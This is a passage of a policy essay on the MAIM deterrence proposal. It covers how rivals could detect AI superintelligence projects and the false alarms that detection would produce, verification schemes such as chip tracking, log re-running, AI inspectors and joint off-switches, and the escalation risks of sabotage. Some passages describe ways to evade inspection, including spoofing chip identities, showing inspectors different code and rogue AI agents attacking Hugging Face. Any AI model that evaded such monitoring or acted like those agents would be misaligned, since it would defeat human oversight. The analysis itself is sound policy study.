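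Written tests are much cheaper and quicker than an eight-week trial, so a workable rule would probably have to rely on them, with some allowance for how much they overstate a model's capabilities. A regulator would also have to leave a margin for retraining, because a model just below the threshold at release may cross it after someone improves it.

Dangerous capabilities are hard to keep from terrorists in practice because open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The last models given to participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came out in August 2025. If a four-month gap also holds for biology, anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model by the end of that year, before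 the trial's results were public.

Open-weight models may not lag in biology as they do in general. A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but a general lag doesn't show whether it did. Some of the leading developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, are Chinese, so an American ban would not bind them. The US government would have to persuade China's that virology is a shared danger, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect both governments to want this kind of bargain. Virology seems a more promising subject for agreement than most, because neither side would give up much by keeping a virologist's skills out of its open-weight models.

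### How long denial can last

Everything the plan would restrict gets cheaper to reproduce over time. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, and better algorithms and chips cut the cost of matching it by two-thirds each year. After four years, it would cost about $1.2 million, which a rich cult could afford. The real rate is uncertain, but any steady decline would eventually bring the cost within such a group's reach.

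Miotti makes a similar argument about superintelligence. He thinks that within a few years building it could take too few resources for governments to monitor, and that terrorists might eventually be able to build it too. He is campaigning for an international ban and has reason to stress how little time is left. A reader who replied to Hendrycks's commentary thought this fear far-fetched, since no terrorist group will beat American companies that spend billions. The reader is right about the first superintelligence, but a terrorist group might still be able to build or download one ten years later.

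Denial measures delay terrorists' access to dangerous capabilities, some for much longer than others. Chip controls might keep a terrorist group from training its own frontier model for many years. Safeguards on a closed model protect the public only until an open-weight model can do the same things, which takes months by current estimates.

Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists supports deterrence, and would have to continue for at least as long as deterrence lasts. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will hold for some years while states prepare arrangements they can verify.

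The time also helps people working on defences, though some need much more of it than others. The partners who received Mythos early could repair software before attackers had anything comparable, and a head start of four to seven months is long enough to fix many flaws. It is far too short to develop, test and stockpile vaccines, so for biology the decision not to publish the weights matters more than anything a developer can do afterwards.

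## Can rivals see enough of each other's AI projects?

A government cannot deter a bid for superintelligence that it doesn't know about. It also has to find out what the rival's project is doing, how close it is to success, and whether there is still time to stop it. The time a state needs to get from permitted activity to a dangerous capability is called the breakout time. Within that time, spies must notice the project, analysts must confirm what it is, leaders must agree on a response, and sabotage must take effect.

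If inspectors visit a datacenter every three months, a project that starts the day after a visit can run for three months before anyone looks. If a rival government then needs six weeks to confirm the finding and decide what to do, and a month to carry out the sabotage, the project will have run for five and a half months. That is soon enough if breakout takes a year, but not if it takes six weeks. Nuclear inspectors plan around the same constraint. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could make it into a bomb that quickly, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work. It can set these deadlines because physicists know roughly how long the work takes, whereas nobody knows how long breakout would take with AI.

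### What outsiders can see

Analysts can find a large datacenter in satellite photographs and estimate its power consumption from its cooling equipment and grid connections. They can also track purchases of advanced chips, since few companies make them. Scientists' movements sometimes reveal a project too, as can a halt in their publications. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A similar silence would mean less today, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

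Even the visible signals can be misleading, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A customer in one country can rent computing in another. The US Commerce Department recently restricted Chinese organisations' access to advanced processors through overseas datacenters, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An American analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have missed the ones Chinese organisations were using abroad.

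Photographs don't reveal a developer's algorithms. Outsiders also can't easily tell how a developer is using its chips, because the same building can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI research agents. It is hardest for them to judge how much of the research AI does on its own. Even METR, working from Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for the company's speedup, and a foreign intelligence service would normally have less information.

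A rival can probably learn that a very large AI project exists, but whether that project is a bid for supremacy depends mostly on things the rival cannot see.

### Missed breakouts and false alarms

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. A government could miss a real breakout. For example, American intelligence might overlook a powerful new model design in China, and China would have superintelligence before the United States responded. Or a government could mistake normal work for a breakout. China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials might take this for a surge towards superintelligence and sabotage the project. Arnold generally supports MAIM, and his essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits,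 but he thinks both mistakes are likely enough to undermine MAIM.

His main complaint is that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely too much on computing power, chips and datacenters as measures of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which cost much less and needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

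The example is strong evidence that chips are a poor proxy, but weaker evidence that a state could break out in secret. A few weeks before R1, DeepSeek had published a detailed report on its predecessor, including how much computing the training took, so outsiders could have seen much of what was coming if they had paid attention. R1 also brought DeepSeek close to the leaders but did not put it beyond their reach.

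Arnold also fears that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to understand it and react. He adds that uncertainty about speed is itself dangerous. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack at once, and waiting looks reckless if acting too late means permanent domination by its rival. Each side knows that the other reasons this way, so either may expect an attack and decide to strike first.

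The fear of being sabotaged first gives rivals only a fairly weak reason to sabotage each other's AI projects early. A surprise attack on missiles may destroy the weapons that would otherwise have hit the attacker, but wrecking a rival's datacenter leaves the rival's hackers free to wreck the attacker's own, unless the hacking depended on that datacenter. The fear of domination is still a reason to act early.

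The number of places to watch is another difficulty. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites, plus a few in allied countries. He thinks China can still monitor its rival more easily, because American laboratories are badly guarded and Chinese ones operate under a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Open-weight releases partly offset the American disadvantage, since anyone can study the models that Chinese companies publish. If Arnold is right, the United States is more likely than China to act on a wrong guess. But the United States is also ahead, so for now the projects that most need watching are easier to watch.

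Finally, the access that lets a spy judge a rival's progress also lets the spy steal from it, and the target can't tell which is happening. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to make its programme look less advanced than it is. American companies, however, are tempted to exaggerate their progress to impress investors, so a foreign analyst who took their announcements literally might wrongly conclude every few months that a breakout was under way.

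Arnold recommends that governments set clear thresholds for action and track algorithms, model designs, data efficiency, talent and energy as well as the three familiar measures. Tracking more indicators would help catch a breakout that needed few chips, but it could also produce more false alarms. If each of his eight indicators gave a false alarm 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 57 percent of the time. A government would therefore have to weigh the indicators together rather than react to whichever one looked worst. The indicators he adds also include the hardest to observe.

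### How many alarms would be true

Even good intelligence may produce mostly false alarms when real bids for supremacy are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of suspected projects are real bids, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 suspected projects, the agency flags 45 of the 50 real bids and 95 of the 950 harmless projects. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 percent, are correct.

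The agency is right about nine projects in ten, but about two in three of its alarms are false because harmless projects are much more common than real bids. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, only nine or ten harmless projects trigger an alarm, and 83 percent of alarms are true. The agency misses five real bids either way.

No country has 1,000 candidates, but an agency would review the same ones repeatedly. If it reviewed Arnold's dozen laboratories every month and none of them was making a bid, a 10 percent error rate would still produce about 14 false alarms a year, and a 1 percent rate would produce one or two.

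The agency can also re-examine every flagged project with the same accuracy and act only when the second check agrees. Then 81 percent of the remaining alarms are true, which is nearly as good as with the inspections. But the agency now misses nine or ten of the 50 real bids, and a short breakout may not leave time for a second check. The improvement also depends on the two checks having different errors, so looking twice at the same misleading chip shipment wouldn't help.

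Whether a 32 percent chance is enough to act on depends on how bad the government thinks a missed breakout would be compared with a mistaken attack. If it thinks a missed breakout would be ten times as bad, and it has no time to learn more, it does better on average to act on any alarm with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being true. It would then knowingly sabotage projects that were probably harmless. Better inspection would not change that threshold, but it would leave the government with far fewer false alarms to act on.

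Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Arnold's problems would arise in any race for superintelligence, because rivals would watch each other nervously and misread the evidence even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This seems right, but MAIM also asks governments to prepare the means of sabotage and to regard its use as legitimate, and a government with a plan ready is more likely to act on a false alarm than one without. Their reply therefore depends on whether governments would adopt MAIM's stabilising measures, above all inspection.

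### What inspectors could check

Researchers have described many methods for verifying AI agreements, but few are ready to use. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warned that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined cheats.

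| Method | Stage of development | What it cannot detect or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs and power data | In use | What the chips are computing |
| Chip location checks | Early commercial software | What the chips are computing; chips without the feature |
| Re-running samples of logged training | Researchers have tested parts of it on small models | Work on undeclared chips, which leaves no log |
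| Monitors on power use and network traffic | Experimental | Whether people or AIs are directing the research |
| AI inspectors that report only a verdict | Proposal | Anything the host manages to keep from the inspector |
| Jointly held off-switches | Proposal | Chips that lack the switch |

Chip location checks are among the verification methods closest to practical use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built optional software that locates chips by timing their signals. An owner could cheat by extracting the secret code that identifies a chip and installing it in another device at the chip's expected location.

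Location checks also depend on who makes the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, after American lawmakers had proposed compulsory tracking. The Chinese government may see a feature that reassures the American government as a tool for spying or sabotage. China is also trying to do without American chips. TechRadar reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says China is ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is building its own, although he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, American location software will cover a shrinking share of the chips used for advanced AI.

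Inspectors could learn what a developer's chips are doing by checking its records and repeating some of the work. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips save occasional fingerprints of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a full log. Inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random, re-run the matching parts of the log and see whether they get the same results. They wouldn't have to repeat much of the work. If a developer has falsified 2 percent of its log, re-running 100 random segments gives inspectors an 87 percent chance of hitting at least one false segment.

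This works only for chips the inspectors know about, so it needs a reliable inventory first. It also requires a computer that both sides trust to repeat the work without leaking the model, which may be the harder condition to meet.

Monitoring power use and network traffic would reveal fewer of the developer's secrets. Training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions mostly doesn't, so inspectors might tell the two apart without seeing any code. But this distinction wouldn't help much in detecting an intelligence recursion, the main danger MAIM is meant to prevent. A recursion would involve running huge numbers of AI research agents, which looks much more like serving customers than like training. Inspectors might see the agents' experiments, but they could not tell from the traffic whether a person had asked for them.

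Employees are probably the best source on whether anyone still reads the AI's proposals before approving them. Interviews and protected whistleblowing could reveal this in the United States, where AI researchers have publicly criticised their employers. They would work less well in China, where companies must help the state when it asks and an employee who informed foreign inspectors might go to prison.

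### Open Skies, AI inspectors and joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mutual observation they want with the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. The treaty's history is less encouraging than the comparison implies. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected it as a way of spying. States signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War, and the United States and Russia both left within two decades of its taking effect. Aerial photographs would also reveal less about AI projects than about missiles, because they show only the outside of a datacenter, such as its roof and cooling equipment.

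Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors to check what happens inside a facility. An AI would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was keeping to the agreed limits. It could then be erased, so that it wouldn't carry away trade secrets as a human inspector might. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

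Nuclear inspectors have tried to verify warhead material without learning how the warhead was made. From 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency spent six years developing instruments that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The instruments were never put into regular use. Checking whether a container held enough plutonium of the right kind was also far simpler than determining whether a laboratory is attempting a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI on their own.

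Both sides would also have to trust an AI inspector. China would worry that an American one was copying its secrets, and the United States would worry that the Chinese hosts had tampered with it. The two countries could build it together and examine every part, but researchers can't yet inspect a large model and rule out hidden behaviour. The hosts could also show the inspector one set of code and run another. Even a verdict both sides trusted may not be much use in a crisis if it came without details. A president told only that a violation had occurred would have to decide whether to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's AI project without knowing what the violation was, and would have no evidence to show allies or the accused.

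Still, an AI inspector that was good at ruling out ordinary commercial datacenters would be useful even if a determined cheat could fool it, because it would reduce false alarms. In the example above, a tenfold cut in false alarms meant that most of the remaining alarms were real.

*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions joint off-switches only in the phrase "multilateral maiming". One way to build them would be to use chips that stop working unless they receive a new coded permission every few days, with each government holding part of the code. An alarmed rival could then stop a project at once, without missiles or hacking. This would take far less time than sabotage, and it would also help in an accident, provided the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere.

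It is hard to decide whose consent should be needed to switch the chips off. If both governments have to agree, the one making the bid will refuse, so the switch won't deter it. If either can act alone, each gives the other power over its datacenters, including those its hospitals and banks depend on, and can expect threats to use that power in unrelated disputes. Limiting the switch to a few very large projects would reduce the danger of blackmail, but a project could then escape it by spreading its work over ordinary datacenters. Existing chips also lack the switch, and a state planning a secret bid would make sure to keep some of them.

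### A regime without a treaty that needs inspections

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as steadying relations between the great powers "without lengthy treaty negotiations", since states only have to recognise the position they are in. But most of the measures that would make false alarms rarer need agreement. For example, China would have to consent before anyone could inspect its datacenters, install monitors in them or fit their chips with a shared switch. Hendrycks and Khoja more or less accept this, writing that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

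MAIM's advocates still argue that the threat of sabotage gives rivals a motive to consent to inspection. The Cold War gives this some support, because two rivals who threatened each other did move from espionage to inspection. Both superpowers first spied on each other without permission, using aircraft and then satellites. In 1972 they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, which turned tolerated spying into an agreed method of verification. In 1987 they accepted inspectors at missile bases. But those inspections came 32 years after Eisenhower's proposal, and MAIM's advocates hope for only some years of deterrence before something better replaces it.

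The threat of sabotage can also make a state less willing to admit inspectors. An inspector who learns what a datacenter is doing may also learn where its cooling pumps are and how its staff log in, which would help a saboteur. Even a government doing nothing its rivals would object to has reason to protect these details, along with its companies' trade secrets. Inspections posed less of this risk to the nuclear powers, because a submarine at sea stayed hidden even if inspectors had visited its base.

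This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a state would confirm its belligerent intentions by refusing transparency, at least if it was also hardening its projects. Suppose again that 5 percent of projects are bids, and that every bidder refuses inspection. If states refuse inspection of only 2 percent of harmless projects, a project closed to inspectors has a 72 percent chance of being a bid. If they refuse for 40 percent of harmless projects because they fear spies and saboteurs, the chance is 12 percent. Inspections that revealed very little beyond whether a project was a bid would therefore help in two ways, because more of the honest states would accept them and a refusal would then be stronger evidence of a bid.

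The defenders' answer is plausible for easy, limited measures, such as announcing large training runs in advance or registering big datacenters. It is much less convincing for joint off-switches, because a state trying to avoid sabotage would be giving its rival a means to carry it out.

### What the United States and China have set up

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have so far covered accidents and testing, not inspection. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The first exchange took place in September, during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes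 it as candid and constructive, standard diplomatic language that reveals little.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. China confirmed both the next day, though it called the talks an AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The dialogue's name therefore does not show that the two governments are discussing the kind of superintelligence that concerns MAIM.

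Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in charge. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This is similar to Arnold's worry about false alarms. After an accident like July's attack on Hugging Face, Washington could use the dialogue to explain that it had not ordered an attack, but only once it knew what had happened.

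EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to address some of these details. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the questions the two sides would have to settle, including what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

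Both governments had promised to hold that exchange in November. According to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, they later confirmed 27 November as the date. On the 24th, a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as upcoming. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

Nothing announced so far would help either government detect a bid for supremacy. A state making such a bid would not report it as an incident, and the channel does not give anyone access to a datacenter. Agreed practices for testing models might eventually provide a common language for inspections, but both sides would still have to agree to them.

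Trump and Xi reached one understanding directly about the control of AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

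## Would sabotage stay limited, and can deterrence work without it?

A government that sabotages the wrong AI project can probably live with the mistake if the damage is small and the victim doesn't hit back hard. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want sabotage to stay as mild as possible, and they propose an escalation ladder and some rules to keep the ladder stable.

### The ladder and its stabilisers

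The ladder has five steps. A state first uses espionage to find out what its rival is building. If the findings are alarming, it turns to covert sabotage. The next steps are an overt cyberattack, then military strikes on datacenters, and finally wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps to be enough and think strikes are probably unnecessary.

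Escalation ladders come from nuclear strategy. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described one with 44 steps, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war, to show that leaders would have choices in between. The Soviet Union's public doctrine rejected the idea that a nuclear war could stay limited, so the two sides may never have recognized the same steps. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this by having governments make the steps clear in advance. A state that knows its rival is ready to disable a dangerous project should be less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a datacenter for the start of a war.

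That would help, but agreeing on the order of the steps doesn't determine how a victim will respond. China could accept that a cyberattack is milder than a missile and still treat a cyberattack on its largest datacenter as an act of war. It might also be unable to tell whether hackers who had broken into a datacenter's power supply were there to stop one AI project or to prepare for a war over Taiwan.

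Hendrycks and colleagues would also put large datacenters in remote places, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer civilians, and the victim might respond less violently. But that would also make it easier for a leader to order the strike, so a state that fears sabotage has a reason to build its datacenters near civilians instead. Karl Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilian populations, because an attack there looks more likely to escalate. His paper is one of five commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and presented in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

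The last stabiliser is a rule against fortification. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. An AI version would be an understanding that neither side puts its largest projects beyond the reach of sabotage.

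An agreement to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage would be harder to write than the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Interceptors and their radars have one main purpose, and satellites can find them. Good computer security stops thieves and disgruntled employees as well as rival governments, so nobody wants a company to do without it. Mueller adds that it would be difficult to make the American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, since it is very large, has spare capacity in many places and belongs mostly to private companies. Such an agreement might also not last. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002 because it wanted a defence against smaller states such as North Korea, even though that meant giving up limits it had agreed with Moscow. AI developers have the same motive to protect themselves against pariah states, and China would find it hard to tell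 that protection from defences against its own sabotage.

### Deterring the saboteur

MAIM's advocates mostly describe deterrence as restraining the leading state. But that state probably has nuclear weapons too, and it can threaten anyone who sabotages its projects.

American policy has left room for such a threat. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's statement of nuclear policy, reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" but allowed that these could include major non-nuclear attacks on American civilians or infrastructure. Many readers took this to cover a severe enough cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on such American warnings when they defend vague red lines. The vagueness is awkward for MAIM, because a rival that wanted to disable American datacenters and their power supply would have to find out where the line was.

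James Fearon makes a broader version of this argument in the RAND and Perry World House volume. He thinks a nuclear state can resist coercion on any matter it cares about enough, by raising the risk of nuclear war or even using a few nuclear weapons. He uses this to argue that a country with AGI could not coerce China. If he is right, a country without AGI could not easily coerce the country leading in AI by threatening its datacenters either.

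However, hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over one ruined training run. Mueller expects nuclear weapons to discourage attacks large enough to cripple either country's AI industry, which would take more than a few small attacks with low casualties. He thinks a subtle or limited attack below some threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Neither the attacker nor the victim can be certain in advance where that threshold is.

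Rivals can probably use the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but nuclear weapons make the top steps very dangerous. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that sabotage would usually be mild. However, MIRI reviewed the methods and found that the mild ones would probably only delay a project. That is a problem for deterrence, because a leader who expects rivals to stop at the third step can accept the delay and keep racing.

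The leader could try to stop even mild sabotage by threatening to do the same in return. Mueller doubts this would be enough. He and his RAND colleagues compare the exchange to trading a rook for an opponent's queen, which a state losing the race would gladly do. To deter that state, the leader must threaten something the state values more than its AI programme, which means escalating. Such a threat is also harder to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the leader more.

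### How sabotage has gone before

Governments tolerate a lot from each other at the lowest steps of escalation. In February 2024, American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently so they could disrupt services in a future crisis. The United States issued public warnings and tried to remove the hackers but did not use force.

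Even an air strike can stay limited when nobody talks about it. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and did not admit it for more than ten years. Syria denied that there had been a reactor and did not retaliate. If Israel had boasted, the Syrian government would have found it much harder to do nothing. This is somewhat of a reason not to make the escalation ladder public, because a government that has told its citizens exactly which acts amount to an attack cannot easily pretend that one of them never happened.

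Hendrycks and Khoja cite Iran as a precedent, but the conflict there did not stay limited to covert sabotage. Stuxnet's sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges came to light in 2010. In June 2025 American bombers openly struck Iranian nuclear sites. By March 2026 the two countries were in a wider conflict, during which Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

The open strikes on Iran came about 15 years after the covert sabotage, and they can't be attributed to Stuxnet alone because Iran and the United States had many other disputes. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But the sabotage only slowed the nuclear programme, which later recovered, so the reason for the strikes remained and the attackers eventually used stronger methods. MAIM's advocates would expect a similar escalation if covert sabotage of an AI project failed, except that the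 next step might come within weeks.

As far as anyone knows, Iran struck the datacenters because they were valuable American property within its reach, not as a preventive attack on AI. Mueller had already pointed out that AI facilities could come under attack in a war that began over something else, such as Taiwan. The strikes also suggest that the escalation ladder omits a step, in which an attacker hits an American company's computers in a third country. Because this avoids bombing American soil, it may seem safer than it is.

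None of these cases involves one nuclear power openly wrecking a project that another considered vital. Nuclear powers have avoided trying this, which is the closest thing to evidence on whether such sabotage would stay limited.

### Blaming the wrong state

The victim of sabotage cares a great deal about who did it, even if the saboteur may not care whether anyone finds out, as MAIM's defenders say. No country could bomb American datacenters anonymously, but a quieter attack might stay hidden. Mueller thinks that an attacker who expects to stay hidden may be very difficult to deter with threats of retaliation, though he adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. So rivals are most likely to use quieter attacks, which are also the ones a victim is most likely to blame on the wrong party.

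Suppose American analysts are 70 percent sure that China sabotaged a datacenter, and the president retaliates. There is a 30 percent chance that China did nothing, in which case its leaders would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and might conclude that the accusation was a pretext. Russia, whose AI programme is weak, might benefit from such a mistake.

An attack by a non-state group could also set off a conflict between states. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* imagines such a group using a jailbroken model to black out part of the American power grid. Influential hawks blame China on circumstantial evidence, a rash president retaliates against Chinese power grids, and the two countries end up firing missiles. The essay considers this unlikely within a year or two. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence, but its early steps no longer seem far-fetched,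 since OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times to test how American officials might handle a related crisis. Participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, according to a report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series. Establishing who was behind the attack became a key issue because the international response depended on it. The crisis channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September could help with this if each believed what the other told it.

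### How much risk of war is worth taking?

A rough calculation shows how the likelihood of a real bid, the effectiveness of sabotage and the danger of war fit together. Suppose a rival's successful bid would cost a government 100 and a war would cost it 1,000. Sabotage works 80 percent of the time. The government is 32 percent sure that the suspicious project is a real bid, which was the share of true alarms in the earlier example. On average, sabotage saves it

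0.32 × 0.8 × 100 = 25.6

If q is the chance that sabotage starts a war, the expected loss from that war is 1,000 × q, so the government should act only if q is below 25.6 / 1,000, or about 2.6 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives different limits.

| Changed assumption | Highest chance of war worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Inspections make the government 83 percent sure | 6.6% |
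| The government is completely sure | 8% |
| Sabotage works only 40 percent of the time | 1.3% |
| The victim always retaliates in kind, at a cost of 20 | 0.6% |
| A successful bid would cost 1,000, as much as a war | 26% |

The numbers are invented, but better intelligence should generally raise the limit only modestly, because even a government that is certain still has to worry about war. The government's beliefs about the stakes should matter much more. If it thinks a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as a war, it should accept a one-in-four chance of war to sabotage a project that is probably harmless.

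A threat to bomb datacenters is believable only if the government making it thinks a rival's success would be catastrophic. But a government that thinks so will also be willing to attack on poor evidence. It is hard to see how MAIM could make the threat credible without also creating the danger of a premature attack.

Covert sabotage looks better than missile strikes in this calculation. If sabotage works 40 percent of the time and has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a war, its expected benefit is 12.8 and its expected harm is 5. A strike that works 80 percent of the time and has a 20 percent chance of starting a war has an expected benefit of 25.6 and an expected harm of 200. A government that reasoned this way would stay at the bottom of the escalation ladder, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

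Even a small risk of war from each act of sabotage adds up, though. In the earlier example, monthly reviews of a dozen innocent laboratories produced about 14 false alarms a year. If a government answered each one with covert sabotage, the chance of starting a war would be about 7 percent a year, and about 50 percent over ten years, even if no one made a real bid.

Waiting for better evidence would avoid many of these mistakes, but it gives the rival time. Suppose sabotage carries a 2 percent chance of war. Acting at once is then worth 25.6 − 20 = 5.6. If the government waits until it knows whether the bid is real, it can leave harmless projects alone, but suppose sabotage then works only 40 percent of the time. Waiting is worth 0.32 × (40 − 20) = 6.4, slightly more than acting at once. If the success rate falls to 30 percent, waiting is worth only 3.2, and the government does better to sabotage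 the project at once, even though it is probably harmless.

Mazarr thinks the success rate could fall to zero, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent the attack. Each side would therefore watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. He and his two RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This criticism accepts the assumptions of MAIM's advocates. If superintelligence instead arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects, there is no single deadline for an attack, and governments have time to wait.

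Leaders' usual behavior is somewhat reassuring. Mueller points out that hostility between states is common but war is rare, particularly in the past 80 years, and that when leaders do go to war, they generally avoid risks they know to be large. He doesn't attribute this to wisdom, and says that when major wars do happen, clever leaders with reasonably good information have typically made poor decisions.

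### Is the race itself to blame?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they did to Arnold, that the race would create these dangers even without MAIM. If so, critics should compare MAIM with an unrestrained race rather than with peace.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives this reply some support. It models the race mathematically as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, they play once and get the most economic growth if they cooperate, but in equilibrium both sabotage because the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. Each country is then better off by 1 if it sabotages, whatever the other does.

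Three extensions of the model each make competition fiercer and the situation less stable: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because players who will meet again can often cooperate by threatening to punish cheating later. A possible explanation is that AGI could make one player so strong that the threat of later punishment no longer deters it.

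In the model, rivalry alone can lead to sabotage. This does not establish that real governments face the same payoffs, and RAND assumes that states weigh the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks. The finding about preemptive strikes also supports MAIM's critics, because MAIM calls for states to keep preventive attack available.

Results from exercises with human players are consistent with the model's assumptions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised a simulated president during an acute AI crisis. Participants who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which matches the table above. This evidence is limited, because there were only six runs and the players didn't have to live with the consequences.

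The idea of striking datacenters also appears outside the MAIM proposal. The American analyst Jacob Stokes wrote in 2026 that, if China made a surprise breakthrough and was close to AGI, the United States should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on the datacenters that train and run the system. The side that is ahead could also be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

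MAIM could strengthen the temptation to sabotage rivals, though Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it did not create that temptation. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what AGI can do, and he advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. Yet MAIM works only if governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive. If Fearon is right that superintelligence would not overcome nuclear deterrence, MAIM's advocates would be teaching governments to fear a threat that doesn't exist and asking them to prepare attacks to stop it.

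If MAIM succeeded in postponing superintelligence, it would also prolong the uncertainty about each side's progress. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Mueller, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far a rival has got, and suggests that a faster, more open race could be more stable because both sides would understand their situation sooner. Miles Brundage would presumably welcome the delay, because he thinks the speed of the race leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state which thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail would feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

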